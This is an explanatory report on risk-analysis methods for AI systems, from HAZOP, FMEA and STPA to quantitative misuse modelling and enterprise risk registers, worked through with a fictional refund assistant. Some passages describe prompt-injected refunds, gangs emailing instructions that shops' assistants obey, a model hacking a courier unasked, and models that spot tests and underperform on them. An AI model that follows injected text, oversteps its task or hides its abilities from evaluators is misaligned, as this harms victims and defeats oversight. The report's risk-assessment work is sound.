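Risk standards cover harms that need no attacker. ISO defines a risk source as any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Ziosi and colleagues give examples that involve no adversary, such as unclear decision-making authority, poor data and badly specified objectives. In practice, departments can miss such problems when each checks only its own area. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that passes two reviews. Security testers check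 its software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board checks its mechanical parts, but neither notices that misleading sensor data could make it move dangerously. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues suggest treating adversaries as one external cause of risk to consider during risk identification.

A team can find harms that need no attacker by starting from the harm and looking for its possible causes. If the assistant sends a customer's address to the wrong person, that person may have posed as the customer or may have the same name.

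### HAZOP and its guidewords

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for industrial plants. Analysts divide a diagram of the process into sections. In each section, they combine a guideword with a quantity, so "more" and "temperature" give "temperature too high". They then ask what could cause this deviation, what would follow and which safeguards exist. *Risk Analysis of a Fuel Storage Terminal Using HAZOP and FTA* lists seven guidewords: no, less, more, other, inverse, part of and in addition.

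A variant called SHARD has five guidewords that suit software better. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, researchers applied them to 20 points in a robot's sequence of actions, which gave a hundred questions. The retailer can apply them to a single action, the refund:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Refund not given when due | The model takes a claim for a general complaint | Customer |
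| Commission | Refund given when none is due | A customer asks how returns work, and the model treats this as a claim | Retailer |
| Early | Refund given before the goods come back | The program doesn't wait for the warehouse | Retailer |
| Late | Refund given too late | The claim waits in a queue for staff | Customer |
| Value | Wrong amount refunded | The model overlooks a discount, or two of three items | Either |

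The threat model covered refunds that the retailer should not have paid. "Omission" and "late" bring in the customer who is owed money.

HAZOP suits a process with clear steps and a known intention for each, but it is weaker at following a problem from one step to the next. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a case study of a self-driving bus, warns that analysts can therefore underrate a hazard that later parts of the system fail to correct, or overrate one that those parts would correct.

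### Failure modes and fishbones

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual procedure. For each part or step, analysts list the ways it can fail, with the effects and causes of each failure and the controls that might detect it. They score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.

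Suppose the retailer's team scores duplicate refunds 4 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 2 for detection, which multiply to 40. The detection score is low because duplicate refunds show up in the monthly accounts. A wrongly refused claim might score 4, 3 and 9, which multiply to 108. It gets the higher total, despite being less likely, because it is hard to detect when a customer who gives up leaves no trace in the accounts.

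FMEA suits a process with known steps and staff who have seen them fail. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found that three-quarters of the 62 studies they reviewed used FMEA. They warn against comparing scores between hospitals, because scales and processes vary.

Fishbone analysis works backwards from one event. Analysts write the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and arrange possible causes along its bones. It suits a team that fears a specific event or has just experienced one. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett considered it useful for frontier AI in a 2023 review, because much about frontier AI is uncertain, but ill-suited to causes that interact in complicated ways, such as competition between developers.

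### STPA and unsafe control actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed in the late 2000s, also works backwards from harm. It focuses on control, meaning who or what directs each part of a system and what information they get back.

In STPA, analysts first list the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system, such as two aircraft flying too close together. They then draw a control structure, which shows each controller (a person, a team or a program), the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. Next they look for unsafe control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities: an action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early. Finally, the analysts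 work out loss scenarios, the circumstances in which an unsafe action could occur.

STPA suits systems in which several people and programs share a decision. Analysts can also use it when every component is operating properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can still occur in that case.

### A refund that never arrives

Suppose a customer returns a kettle and the assistant approves a $60 refund. The retailer's program sends the refund order, and the model sends the customer a message that the money is on its way. The payment service then rejects the order because the card has expired, and records this in a log that nobody at the retailer reads. Each component has worked as designed, but the customer has not received the refund.

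The loss is the customer's $60. The hazard is a valid claim still unpaid after a week, the period in the retailer's limit for lesser harms. Two control actions are unsafe. The program takes no further action after the payment fails (absent), and the assistant announces the refund before the payment service confirms it (out of sequence). The announcement makes the failure worse because a customer who expects money stops asking for it.

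An expired card is only one cause of this hazard. A fuller search might produce these:

| Type of cause | How a valid claim could remain unpaid |
|---|---|
| Missing feedback | The payment service rejects the refund and nobody reads the log |
| Wrong picture of the situation | The order record shows "delivered", but the courier left the parcel at another house |
| Faulty decision | The model overlooks a claim that doesn't contain the word "refund" |
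| Poor coordination | In December, claims above $200 wait ten days for staff |
| Change over time | The supplier updates the model, which begins to demand receipts that the retailer doesn't require |
| Another control | A filter against hostile instructions blocks an email that reads "Refund my order immediately" |

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI, and the first five types of cause follow it. It adds change over time because retraining, updates or wider use can make an AI system's existing safeguards inadequate. The sixth type shows why the engineers and the safety analysts should share their findings. A filter that reduces T1, the refund triggered by text in an email, could increase wrongful refusals, and the engineers would see only the reduction in T1.

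The retailer might not notice either, because its accounts show every refund it pays but not those it should have paid. Hospitals have a similar problem with AI that predicts illness. *Validation is not enough* found that such systems can deteriorate after deployment while staff are still waiting for the patient outcomes that would reveal the decline.

To fill the gap, the retailer could recheck a random sample of refusals. Its limit is fewer than 20 wrongful refusals a month, which is less than 1% if 2,000 refusals a month still stand after a week. If a clerk rechecked 300 of those and found no mistakes, the retailer could be about 95% confident that it was within the limit.

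The choice of remedy matters too. Among the radiotherapy studies, Hindmarsh and colleagues found that the most common recommendations were new or changed procedures (62%), more checks (54%) and training (44%). Most remedies added work, and very few studies proposed a redesign that would remove the source of the failure. For the retailer, adding work would mean having a clerk read the payment log every morning. A redesign would hold back the "on its way" message until the payment service confirms the refund, and automatically ask the customer for another card if the payment fails.

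### What STPA has added for AI systems

Rismani and colleagues' 2023 study of an image generator provides the most direct comparison with another method. They applied both FMEA and STPA to the preparation of the generator's training data, and each analysis produced 22 entries. Both showed that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words. The STPA list also included problems between teams, such as the possibility that the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use.

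This finding is useful, but it may reflect the scope of each analysis more than the method. The FMEA covered only the filtering steps, whereas the control structure for STPA included both teams. If "agree the requirements" had been a step in the FMEA, the analysts might have found the delay there too. The same researcher also led both analyses, so they were not independent.

One study in the radiotherapy review used both methods. It identified 132 failure modes using FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios using STPA. These totals count different things, so they don't show which method found more.

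Other researchers have used STPA to examine how people work with AI. One case in a 2024 paper by Rismani and colleagues is a system, in development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy and fairness acceptable, yet a doctor could still make the wrong diagnosis by trusting a mistaken alert or misreading a correct one. The researchers also noticed that if a hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the software in effect controls the decision. The retailer would have the same problem if its staff had ten seconds to approve each refund the assistant recommended.

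In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) found similar hazards in AI-assisted diagnosis, including too much or too little trust in the system and unclear explanations. They judged that STPA addresses these hazards more explicitly than HAZOP, but they did not test the two methods side by side. They also excluded poor data and algorithm failures, so their analysis would not replace an examination of the model itself.

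STPA can also reveal conflicts between reasonable requirements. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the appointment to explain why. The colleagues need prompt notice and the user needs privacy, so the analysts derived a requirement for each. The refund assistant could make a similar mistake if someone returned a present and the reply listed everything else the giver had ordered.

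AI can make such analyses faster, though not necessarily better. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not have thought of one hazard, that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They still had to decide which hazards mattered, and chose three to design controls for.

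AI tools for safety analysis can have hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards include an unrecorded call to the language model and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

Most of this evidence consists of demonstrations by researchers who favour STPA. They show that analysts can use STPA to find plausible hazards in AI systems, but not that it reduces harm or finds hazards that a good brainstorming session would miss.

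### People whom the diagram leaves out

A system diagram shows only who exchanges data with the assistant. The impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires also covers other people, and includes the effects of intended use and foreseeable misuse. The organisation must then consider the results in its risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment.

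For the refund assistant, the assessor might call the courier company and learn that every refund for a missing parcel counts against the driver, who does not appear in the engineers' diagram. If the assistant accepts such claims more readily than the clerks did, drivers could lose work over parcels they delivered.

An impact assessment can also reveal a flaw in the retailer's limits. Suppose 4,000 valid claims arrive each month, 200 of them from customers who write in poor English. The assistant wrongly refuses 8 of these 200 claims and 10 of the other 3,800. The total of 18 meets the limit of fewer than 20, but customers who write in poor English are about 15 times as likely to have a valid claim refused. The retailer therefore needs a limit on differences between groups as well as on the total.

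Hong and colleagues argue that impact-assessment templates help identify fairly obvious harms related to a system's purpose but are less useful for analysing its components and controls. It therefore makes sense to do both an impact assessment and STPA, using the harms identified in the assessment as the starting losses for STPA.

### Learning from recorded incidents

Teams can also look up what has gone wrong elsewhere. Public collections include the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and AIAAIC, which also records controversies. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The retailer could learn from this case that its $200 limit on the assistant's payments does not restrict what the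 assistant can promise.

Recorded incidents are a poor guide to how often harms occur. Many databases rely on voluntary reports, which Ziosi and colleagues caution may reflect public attention more than likelihood or severity. For example, news coverage might include a chatbot that insults a customer but miss a thousand unpaid refunds of $15. The databases also can't contain kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

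Deciding which incidents are relevant takes judgement. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC to new products by features such as technology, users and setting. An AI judge preferred its suggestions to those of a simpler system in 86% of comparisons. The judge assessed how relevant the suggestions seemed, so the result doesn't show whether they predicted real failures. The researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, in response to comments from 21 people who tried the tool. The retailer should likewise ask whether it has a safeguard that the other company lacked, and should not dismiss an airline's experience just because it is in a different industry.

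With these methods, the retailer's team can add six hazards to the six threats:

| | Hazard | How the team found it | Who could be harmed | What the team doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | A valid claim is refused or remains unpaid after a week | Guidewords, STPA | Customers | How often this happens, since nobody counts |
| H2 | An honest customer is paid twice, or too much | Guidewords, FMEA | The retailer | Whether the accounts show every case |
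| H3 | The assistant gives unsafe advice about a product | The scope statement | Customers and their households | Whether the model recognises "the plug gets warm" as a safety question |
| H4 | A reply to a genuine question reveals someone's private details | STPA | Anyone in the order database | Which details the model can see |
| H5 | The assistant treats some groups worse than others | Impact assessment | Customers, delivery drivers | Error rates for each group |
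| H6 | The assistant promises something the retailer's policy doesn't allow | Incident records | The retailer, customers | Which promises the law would oblige the retailer to keep |

### Systems without a fixed purpose

These methods work best when analysts can describe what a system should do. HAZOP assumes that a system is safe while every quantity stays within its designed range. Engineers can specify the correct pressure for a hospital's oxygen supply, the subject of *Dynamic risk assessment of hospital oxygen supply system*, but nobody can specify a correct range for everything a language model might write. FMEA is similarly hard to apply because it needs a list of the system's functions, and no complete list exists for a general-purpose model.

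Ziosi and colleagues add that the parts of such systems can interact in ways that analysts struggle to foresee. One proposed remedy is to start from general aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace possible paths to harm from each. Lists of known AI risks can also help, though a long list may look more complete than it is.

Another remedy is to analyse a particular use. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with a specific task because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. Rismani and colleagues (2024) found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for an image generator, so they analysed how a person creates and publishes a single storyboard.

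This approach partly suits the refund assistant. A refund has an amount, a recipient and a due date, so the team can apply the guidewords to it whatever model the supplier provides. The assistant's written replies are much harder to cover, because a customer can ask about anything. The retailer can make the analysis easier by restricting what the assistant may write about, or by using fixed wording for subjects such as product safety, but either change would make the assistant less helpful.

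## Modelling the harm a frontier model could do to others

The retailer needs to know what can go wrong when the refund assistant handles its email. The model's supplier has to consider a wider range of harms because it sells the same model to many customers, some of whom may ask it for help breaking into a company's network. The victims of such an attack may never have dealt with the supplier or the retailer.

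The retailer's engineers could draw their system and trace an email through it, but the harm a frontier model could do to a distant victim also depends on the attackers' skills, the victim's defences and the work of the police, none of which the supplier controls.

A model can harm outsiders because someone misuses it or because of its own actions. The most developed methods deal mainly with misuse, where an analyst can start from records of past attacks and estimate how much the model would help. A model's own actions are harder to study. Suppose a customer asks the model why a delivery is late, and the model breaks into the courier's computers to find out. There is no attacker to study and little history to learn from. A capability test can show that the model is able to do this, but not how often it would.

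### The four components of Campos and colleagues

Campos and colleagues propose a risk-management framework for developers of frontier models. It has four components, which combine methods from older industries with newer ones from AI:

| Component | What the developer does | Taken from older industries | Taken from AI practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Lists known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm | Event trees and fault trees, from nuclear power and aviation | Catalogues of AI risks, and testers who explore a model without a fixed list |
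| Analysis and evaluation | Sets a limit on risk and turns it into thresholds that people can measure | Limits on probability and severity, from nuclear power and aviation | Commitments to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability |
| Treatment | Introduces controls and keeps measuring both the model and the controls | Information security | Filters on requests and answers, and training that makes a model safer |
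| Governance | Decides who owns each risk, who challenges decisions and who checks the work | Risk committees from finance, audit committees from listed companies, protection for staff who report problems from aviation | Outside testing of models |

An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches into what might follow. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes, much like the engineers' attack tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) says that a 1975 US study of nuclear reactors was the first to use both on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

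Campos and colleagues illustrate the second component with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must protect the model against theft to a specified security level, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The example shows how a limit, a test score and a control fit together, but protection against theft would not be enough, because a criminal might get the same help through an ordinary customer account.

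The framework covers that case, because it asks for three kinds of control. Containment limits who can access the model and, for a model that acts on its own, what the model can access. Deployment controls limit what users can do with it. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. Assurance matters most for a model's own actions, but Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a process that gave strong assurance for large language models.

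If a developer cannot reach the required level of control, it has to pause development. Campos and colleagues want most of the analysis finished before the final training run, partly because a company with a release date has an incentive to judge its safeguards adequate. Developers also need to monitor training, since a model could escape control before it goes on sale. Campos and colleagues also want a chief risk officer who advises and challenges the managers but does not make the risk decisions.

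### From a scenario to an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which shares several authors with that framework, sets out six steps for the modelling. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply them to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They use the safety definition of risk and measure harm as victims' financial losses.

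The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers narrowed the 560 combinations from their example lists to nine by favouring attacks that had been common in the past and that AI might affect, and by removing unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates.

They then break each scenario into a sequence of events. The yearly harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues work through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that attackers use against conventional computer systems. They keep a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests. But if each expert imagines a different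 route for each step, the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen.

The next step is to estimate the baseline harm without AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a firm's data and demand payment, the researchers assume ten groups that each make 200 attacks a year. If 6.4% of attacks succeed and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the baseline is $102 million a year. Some of these inputs are rough. Three ways of estimating the number of attacks gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers chose 200 because they trusted the lowest figure most.

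To check the review process, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one expert, and a reviewer who spots a planted error may still accept a wrong number that seems plausible.

Analysts then link each part of the sequence to a test of AI ability. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Some links are weak. For example, the researchers matched the size of the ransom to Cybench because it includes encryption tasks, but they acknowledge that ransoms probably have little to do with either test.

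To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers ask experts about one part of the sequence at a time. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given task were the hardest one its AI model could solve. Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving a best guess and a range for each.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. It draws a value for each part from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts. This produces a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

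### An invented chain: fraud against other shops

The supplier of the refund assistant's model could use the same method to estimate how much its model would help gangs defraud other retailers. Suppose a gang looks for shops whose AI assistants pay refunds, emails instructions that the assistants follow, and collects about $20,000 from each shop before anyone notices.

The supplier has a test of 40 tasks, ranked by difficulty, in which a model tries to trick AI assistants. Its own model can solve everything up to task 24. Two experts then estimate what gangs could do with a model that good:

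| | Gangs without AI | With the model, expert A | With the model, expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of finding a suitable shop | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of writing an email that works | 20% | 40% | 24% |
| Chance of collecting the money | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from each success | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
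| **Yearly harm** | **$2 million** | **$6 million** | **$2.64 million** |

Without AI, the gangs make 2,000 attempts, of which 5% succeed. Expert A estimates that with the model they would make 3,000 attempts and 10% would succeed, adding $4 million a year in harm. Expert B, starting from the same test score, estimates the added harm at $640,000 a year.

If the supplier's limit is $2 million of added harm a year, safeguards must block about half the gangs that want the model's help under expert A's estimate, while under expert B's the supplier could release the model with no safeguards against this fraud. The calculation also assumes that gangs the supplier blocks do not use another company's model.

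The test result is the only measurement of the model in the table, and it affects the estimate only through the experts' opinions about what it means. The test doesn't directly measure how many people would take up fraud. People also chose the scenario, the steps, the baseline and the limit. The table is still useful because it lets the experts see that they disagree about the numbers for gangs and emails. The supplier could help settle the disagreement about emails by paying for a trial in which people try to trick test assistants with and without the model.

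### The nine cybersecurity scenarios

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline for each scenario with two levels of AI. One represents the best models of October 2025, and the other is a hypothetical model that can solve all the tasks in both tests. This table shows the results for the 2025 models:

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated yearly harm compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Changing the payment details on a firm's invoices after a phishing email | Higher, with the largest rise |
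| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing passwords by phishing and selling them | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a bank or online service with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
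| A leading cyber institution | Cutting off power at a regional utility | Higher |
| A leading cyber institution | Cutting off power at a utility serving several US states | Higher |
| A top state cyber unit | Stealing designs from a weapons maker | Lower |

The two falls probably don't show that AI makes anyone safer. One reason for them is an assumption that current AI tools would hinder attackers. The other is that the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than the baselines and left out some of the very high values that had raised the baseline average.

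The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios by simulating five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Murray and colleagues had asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, but the nine who agreed worked only on the remaining scenario, ransomware against small firms.

The researchers also ran the small-firm scenario with the simulated experts to compare the two groups. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total losses by much more, sometimes more than ten times as much. The results for the other scenarios could therefore be much too low, and nobody has checked them against a full panel of people.

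With the simulated experts, the losses from ransomware against small firms were as follows:

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most common result | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the 2025 models, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. When the researchers compared averages, losses were higher with AI than in the baseline. The $103 million here is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline multiplies single best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose average is much higher.

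The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions would make the estimates too high, while the simulated experts' caution would make them too low. Murray and colleagues do not know the net effect. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions but consider the results good enough for setting priorities. For example, AI seems to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, so defenders might concentrate on those stages. But even that comparison depends largely on simulated experts, and the 2025 AI models are now well behind the best available.

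### Hazard pathways and attackers' costs

The method of Murray and colleagues works only for scenarios that someone has already thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how to find scenarios. An assessor examines a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, the assessor asks how the system could cause harm by being good at something and by being bad at it. The assessor then traces pathways forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible.

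Their estimates are also less precise. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which can cover a tenfold range or more, and record their assumptions and uncertainty. Given the 200-fold range for ransomware, broad bands may reflect current knowledge more accurately than a dollar figure. But according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A developer could use the search to find candidate scenarios and then model the most serious ones in detail.

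Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. For a model's own actions, the second probability would have to be that the model takes the harmful action without being asked, which a test of ability cannot measure.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) estimates how far AI reduces the resources an attacker needs. The researchers assemble a set of typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use. Experts then identify the bottlenecks, the stages that take at least 10% of an attack's resources, and the researchers examine how much less these stages take with AI.

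Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, including 40 to find a software flaw and five to write a convincing email. A model that halves the time needed to find the flaw saves 20 days, while one that writes the email instantly saves only five. The first model helps the attacker more, even though the second might make a more impressive demonstration. Comparing the time saved at each step helps developers decide which abilities to test and defenders decide where to add obstacles.

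An analyst cannot estimate harm from the reduction in attackers' effort alone, however. If an attack takes 80 days instead of 100, the same gang could make 25% more attacks, or make the same number in less time. The analyst also needs the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do.

### What the EU Code of Practice and SB 53 require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act until a harmonised standard is available. Its safety measures apply to the most advanced models and cover four main kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must model these risks, under Measure 3.3, and also estimate them. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues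 note, it does not define them, and researchers have not agreed on what they are.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds and safeguards, and how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The law does not require any particular standard, and it leaves the method of assessing risk largely to the developer.

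Two developers could therefore comply with both documents and still produce results that nobody can compare. One might estimate yearly losses in dollars, while the other describes a few scenarios and rates each as high or low. A regulator can ask whether a developer has modelled a risk, but will find it harder to show that the modelling was inadequate.

### How developers' frameworks relate to the standards

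Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The best-known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which all rely on capability thresholds.

In early 2025, Campos and colleagues criticised such frameworks for generally neither building on nor referring to the risk-management literature. They found no well-defined limits on risk, no numerical or partly numerical estimates, and no systematic search for risks. They were proposing an alternative. They also wrote before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so their findings may not apply to later versions of the frameworks.

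This modelling has some links to established methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. A risk model can provide some of that evidence. In work from Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues base their attack stages on the Cyber Kill Chain, a description of attacks by the defence company Lockheed Martin that predates frontier models. This connects their threat model to established security practice, but not to ISO 31000 or the NIST framework.

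Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, offer developers a more direct link. Their guide adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to general-purpose models. The supplier could use it to place each part of the fraud analysis under one of NIST's outcomes:

| Part of the fraud analysis | Outcome in the NIST framework |
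|---|---|
| Gangs use the model to defraud shops | Map 1.1, on uses and foreseeable misuse |
| No more than $2 million of added harm a year | Map 1.5, on risk tolerance |
| The model solves everything up to task 24 | Measure 1.1, on methods of measurement |
| Nobody knows how many new gangs would start | Measure 3.2, on risks that are hard to measure |
| Release the model, add safeguards or wait | Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed |

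The guide also recommends that each organisation take on the tasks it is best informed and equipped to do. The supplier would test how its model could help fraudsters, and each retailer would limit what its own assistant can pay out. The guide is advice from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere on how developers could combine risk management with threat modelling, and it doesn't show that any developer has done so.

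A reader can check whether a developer has done so by picking one threat, such as help with ransomware, and looking in the developer's framework for the limit, scenario, test and safeguard for that threat, and for the person who decides.

### Ability is not risk

Critics of capability thresholds object that a model's ability is only a source of risk. Murray and colleagues argue that a developer that doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) adds that tests measure abilities in isolation, with no clear link to real-world consequences. A model might be below the thresholds for both finding software flaws and running long tasks unaided, yet the two abilities together could still let a gang search thousands of websites for flaws overnight.

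The case for relying on ability is mainly practical, since developers can test a model's ability but have little data on actual harm. Trials that compare people's performance with and without a model are expensive and soon out of date. The alternative is also not ready for the use its supporters intend, since Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their own figures.

Ability tests can also justify precautions when nobody can estimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could make that decision without knowing how many novices would try, and waiting for a reliable probability would be a poor policy when the possible harm is so large.

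This argument gives good support for treating a model's ability as a reason to add safeguards, but weaker support for treating it as evidence that the safeguards are enough. To judge whether they are enough, a developer needs at least a rough account of who would attack, how often the safeguards would stop them, and what would happen when the safeguards failed. The numbers may be poor, but a developer who leaves them out is still making assumptions about these things.

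Both approaches also depend on accurate tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. If the supplier's model could solve task 32 but stopped at task 24 during testing, the capability threshold and the experts' estimates would both be based on a score that was too low.

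## Turning findings into ratings for the enterprise risk register

The retailer's executives have to weigh the refund assistant's six threats and six hazards against risks such as a warehouse fire, a lawsuit or a rise in shipping costs. Knowing that a model can treat text in an email as an instruction doesn't help them much until someone estimates how often this could happen and what it would cost. Organisations usually record such estimates in a risk register, a list of risks with their ratings, owners and controls.

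### From a technical finding to an entry

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report known as IR 8286, explains how to turn cybersecurity findings into enterprise risk ratings. Each important system has its own risk register. Staff at the next level combine these registers, put the ratings on a common scale and rank the risks. The most significant risks then go into an enterprise risk profile, which senior leaders use to allocate money and responsibility.

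A register entry begins with a scenario. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse, but a team can estimate the chance that a storm surge will flood the data centre, damage its servers and interrupt sales. "Prompt injection", the security term for the attack in T1, is just as vague. A usable entry would read, "A stranger emails text that the model treats as an instruction, the retailer's program passes on the refund order, and the retailer loses up to $200."

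The team then adds the likelihood, the impact and the exposure, which is IR 8286's term for the two combined. Other fields cover the response and its cost, the owner and the current status. The team can put the assumptions behind the numbers in a separate detail record, so the register stays short enough for executives to read.

NIST has a broader guide, SP 800-221, for all risks from information and communications technology. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) presents a draft revision, dated 22 October, that uses such registers as input to the enterprise risk profile. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft covers cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains and "super intelligence", among other fields. "Super intelligence" probably means AI, as in some other US agency documents of late 2026. The draft is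 intended to help organisations describe these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with non-technical risks. Comments are due by 7 December. The draft recognises several ways to quantify risk, so a company still has to choose one.

Quinn and colleagues distinguish qualitative ratings, such as "low" and "high", from semi-quantitative ratings, which use numbered bands, and quantitative ratings, which use probabilities and amounts. They prefer quantitative methods where suitable data exist, and consider qualitative ratings useful for an initial assessment or for consequences that are hard to measure.

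### The likelihood-by-impact matrix

A likelihood-by-impact matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. In the common numbered version, a team gives each a score from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The retailer might use these bands:

| Score | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
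| 4 | 50% to 90% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over $1 million |

Suppose risk A has a 9% chance of causing a $900,000 loss, and risk B has an 11% chance of causing a $110,000 loss. The matrix ranks B higher, although A's expected loss, the chance multiplied by the amount, is nearly seven times as large:

| | Likelihood score | Impact score | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
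| A | 2 | 4 | 8 | $81,000 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 12 | $12,100 |

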